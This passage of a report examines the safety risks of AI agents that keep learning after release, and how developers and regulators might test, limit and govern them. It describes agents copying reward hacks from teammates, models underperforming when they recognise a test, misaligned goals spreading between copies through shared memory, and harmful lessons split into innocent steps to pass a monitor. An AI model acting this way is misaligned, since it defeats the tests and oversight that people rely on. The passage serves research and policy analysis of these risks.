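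The number of courses tested limits what a tester can rule out. If 300 randomly chosen courses all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, about 10,000 of a million copies in use would turn out badly. A hostile user can also search for the rare sequence of lessons that makes the system dangerous, rather than choosing lessons at random.

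One example can prove that either obstacle exists, but no number of good runs can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that experiments should determine how severe the problem is in a given system, and that testers can start with current products. They also want developers to choose ways of learning that are easier to forecast. A contractive update rule, for example, brings two copies closer together when they receive the same lesson, so early differences fade. Developers could also stop a copy from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable.

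Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there may be no general-purpose learner that can avoid both obstacles, and say only experiments can settle the question. They also acknowledge that developers may not choose the more predictable designs unless regulation requires it.

### Setting a safety margin

These ideas can be combined with the curve-fitting methods described earlier. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer wants to sell an agent that must stay below 45 out of 100 on a test of breaking into computer networks.

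1. Choose a horizon, which is the most experience a copy can gather before someone retests it or erases what it learned. Here, customers would keep a copy's memory for 96 hours of work.
2. Teach as a capable user would. Skilled instructors who want the agent to succeed teach 20 copies for 48 hours, with good tools and generous feedback. Saved copies average 24, 28, 32 and 36 points after 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours.
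3. Fit a curve and check it. The score rises by 4 points with each doubling of time, and a line through the first three averages correctly predicts the fourth. Since that check covered one doubling, the developer forecasts one doubling ahead, which gives 40 points at 96 hours.
4. Find an upper bound. The developer refits the line to 1,000 random redraws of the tasks and copies, and 95% of the forecasts are at or below 43.
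5. Add a safety margin for what the trial left out, such as a better teacher or better software. On *EdgeBench*, software changes raised scores by about 4 to 6 points, so the developer adds 6. The total is 49, which is over the limit.
6. Shorten the horizon, or don't release the agent. If the software erases each copy's memory after 48 hours, no extrapolation is necessary. The average is 36, its upper bound is 38, and the margin brings the total to 44.
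7. Define what triggers a retest. The list should include a new model, which may learn faster than the old one, as well as more memory, new tools and any sharing of notes between copies. The developer also tests a sample of customers' copies and repeats the trial if they average more than 38 after 48 hours.

Sharing matters because the horizon limits experience, not calendar time. If 20 copies pool their notes, each could draw on up to 960 hours of experience after 48 hours, for which the line predicts about 53 points. That is probably too high, because the copies would learn many of the same things, but the 48-hour trial would no longer support the claim that the agent is safe.

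Even if the average score is below the limit, some copies may still be above it. If individual copies' scores vary around 36 with a standard deviation of 4, about 1.2% of copies, or 1,200 in every 100,000, will score above 45 even without the extra margin. If one dangerous copy could do serious harm, the developer should apply the procedure to a high percentile instead of the average, which requires testing many more than 20 copies.

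The trial also has to test skills that nobody taught the agent. Learning in one area sometimes improves another, so an agent that spends a month repairing programs may become better at breaking into them. And if the agent performs below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested, every later step will start from a score that is too low.

### Learning that changes conduct

An agent may also become more willing to do harm without becoming more capable of it. After a model has acquired most of its abilities, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that learning during use would remove this "last-mover advantage", because anything the model learned later could change the behavior that safety training established.

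The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains how a system's habit of refusing some requests might weaken without an attack. Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, many for legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If CodeBot learns from whether users are satisfied, it will gradually learn to comply when they object. The same weights store new lessons and the habit of refusing, and nothing prevents the new lessons from weakening that habit.

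This argument applies to systems that learn by updating their weights, which few products do. Learning through notes and context leaves the safety training in place, although the narcissism examples show that enough context can outweigh it. The evidence also comes mostly from training by developers. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention that rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it talk about goblins more often. Other researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour made it misbehave more broadly. These cases show that lessons can have unexpected side effects, but not how often ordinary customers would cause them.

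*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a job may reward bad conduct, as when people who bill by the hour become less honest about their time. An agent might also reason about conflicts between its goals, reach an unwelcome conclusion and save it. If developers let weights change during use, one suggested remedy is a small amount of further character training every day.

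### How cheating spreads between agents

The best experimental evidence on conduct is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report any task that was impossible.

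Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record to test whether the lesson lasted. The result depended on what they carried over from the first problem.

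| What carried over to the second problem | Cheated after seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after seeing an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Only notes, read by a fresh agent | 39% | 32% |

With about 168 agents in each group, the 7-point difference in the second row is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. In this experiment, ending the conversation removed most or all of the effect. In another experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The evidence for rapid copying is therefore much stronger than the evidence for lasting change.

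The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem. Agents may also have copied the cheat partly because it showed them code that passed a test they couldn't pass honestly.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more serious version of this. A model might develop a dangerous goal only in rare situations that release tests don't include, and then pass it to other copies through shared code or memory files. The post's real-world example is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. According to the post, deliberate spreading is quite unlikely with current models because they are still poor at long, secret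 plans, but that will probably change.

### What each limit on learning costs

A developer who can't forecast a system's learning well enough can restrict it instead. Every restriction also removes some useful learning.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reset | Learning beyond a set amount of experience | The customer has to teach the same things again |
| Gated learning | Storing lessons that fail a check or come after a cutoff | Delays, and useful lessons that the check rejects by mistake |
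| Rollback | Keeping a harmful change after someone notices it | Useful lessons since the last good save |
| Restricted sharing | One copy's bad lesson reaching the others | Each copy has to learn alone |

*EdgeBench* compared continuous work with fresh restarts, which gives a rough estimate of how much frequent resets reduce performance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 16% lower when everything was erased every two hours. A product could lose less by clearing the agent's notes and keeping its unfinished work. But a customer can get around a reset by saving the notes and pasting them back in, so the developer's trial should include copies that start with the best notes anyone has written.

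Gating can mean that the software stores a lesson only after a monitor approves it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lessons are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also rejects 5% of the harmless ones. It will block 9 harmful lessons and about 50 harmless ones, and let one harmful lesson through. An attacker can get more past the monitor by splitting a harmful lesson into many steps that each look innocent. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that text memories are safer here because a filter can check what the agent kept as well as what it saw.

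Learning stored as text is also easier to roll back, because someone can delete one bad note and leave the rest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, so the developer would have to restore an older version. If the developer saves the weights once a week and discovers a problem three weeks after it began, the customer loses between three and four weeks of learning. The developer also needs a log of updates to tell when the problem began. Restoring the weights doesn't undo the effects of emails the agent sent or notes that other copies have read.

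Restricting sharing can slow learning more than any other limit. In the insurer's example, 20 copies that shared every lesson reached the required score in 8 days, while one copy learning alone took 5.5 months. A compromise is to share only lessons that have passed a review. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record may also help, but nobody has tested whether that stops the copying.

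### Whether existing monitoring is enough

Some people think new methods are unnecessary because developers already check what their systems produce. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon works the same way whether the model learned them in training or from a customer. Most current products also learn only through context and notes, which people can read. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said large-scale learning in the weights of leading models was still fairly distant. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public if the changes to the weights are unlimited and people can't read them.

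Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that filters will remain useful for clearly harmful output. But they object that developers adjust these monitors using the released version of the system. As the system changes, a monitor may miss new kinds of failure or flag things the system has since learned to do properly. It may also detect a new ability only when someone uses it.

Vaid's reviewer experiment supports both sides. The reviewer caught almost every cheat, so ordinary checking would have kept most bad code out of the finished product. But a third of the agents that saw a rejected cheat still cheated. Checking outputs is probably enough when someone can check every output and undo every mistake. It protects much less against a single harmful action that nobody can reverse, such as leaking a company's customer records.

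Another objection is that testers already train models on dangerous material before release to see what they could become. This can give a generous upper bound on ability, and a developer whose model passes such a test has less need for long courses. But testers learn little from it about how a model's conduct will change over months of ordinary work, or what an agent can do with good notes and tools.

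### How the law treats systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifically addresses systems that keep learning after release. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must put them through a conformity assessment before sale and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Results from a long period of instruction could supply that description. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

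The Act treats general-purpose models differently, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that such thresholds become less reliable when models gain abilities in use. An agent's notes, for example, can improve its abilities without increasing the computing used to train it.

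Wilf-Townsend also asks who should be liable if an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally. The agent may not have been able to detect the change, and the original developer, which has the expertise to detect it, no longer controls what the model learns. Another company may also have adapted the model for insurers. A log of what the model learned, and when, would at least help a court work out what happened.

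American medical-device law has the most developed procedure. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's guidance distinguishes changes made to every device from changes that differ between sites, such as when software adapts to one hospital's scanner. The procedure works partly because a device has a narrow purpose. A plan for a general-purpose agent would have to cover almost anything a customer might teach it.

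No federal law yet limits what a general-purpose AI system can become after release. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers to publish a report when they deploy a "new or substantially modified" model, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A copy that learns at a customer's firm doesn't fit that wording well, because the developer hasn't deployed anything new. Other parts of the bill could apply after release. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and licensed outside organizations would continually assess the largest developers, according to BillTrack50. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

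Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but the test result could still go out of date unless someone repeats the test. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those powers could be better suited to systems that change after release.

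### What developers' own policies cover

Redwood Research compared recent safety documents from five developers and found that only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. Anthropic wasn't worried, mainly because Mythos wasn't good enough at long-term planning to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agrees, but objects that the report's overall risk assessment doesn't mention this danger again. Redwood Research wants developers to assess whether a model's motivations will stay stable throughout its use.

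Some earlier safety frameworks contained rules for repeating tests. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies. Those rules mainly covered the developer's own improvements to a model, so a customer's copy could have learned for six months while in use without triggering a retest.
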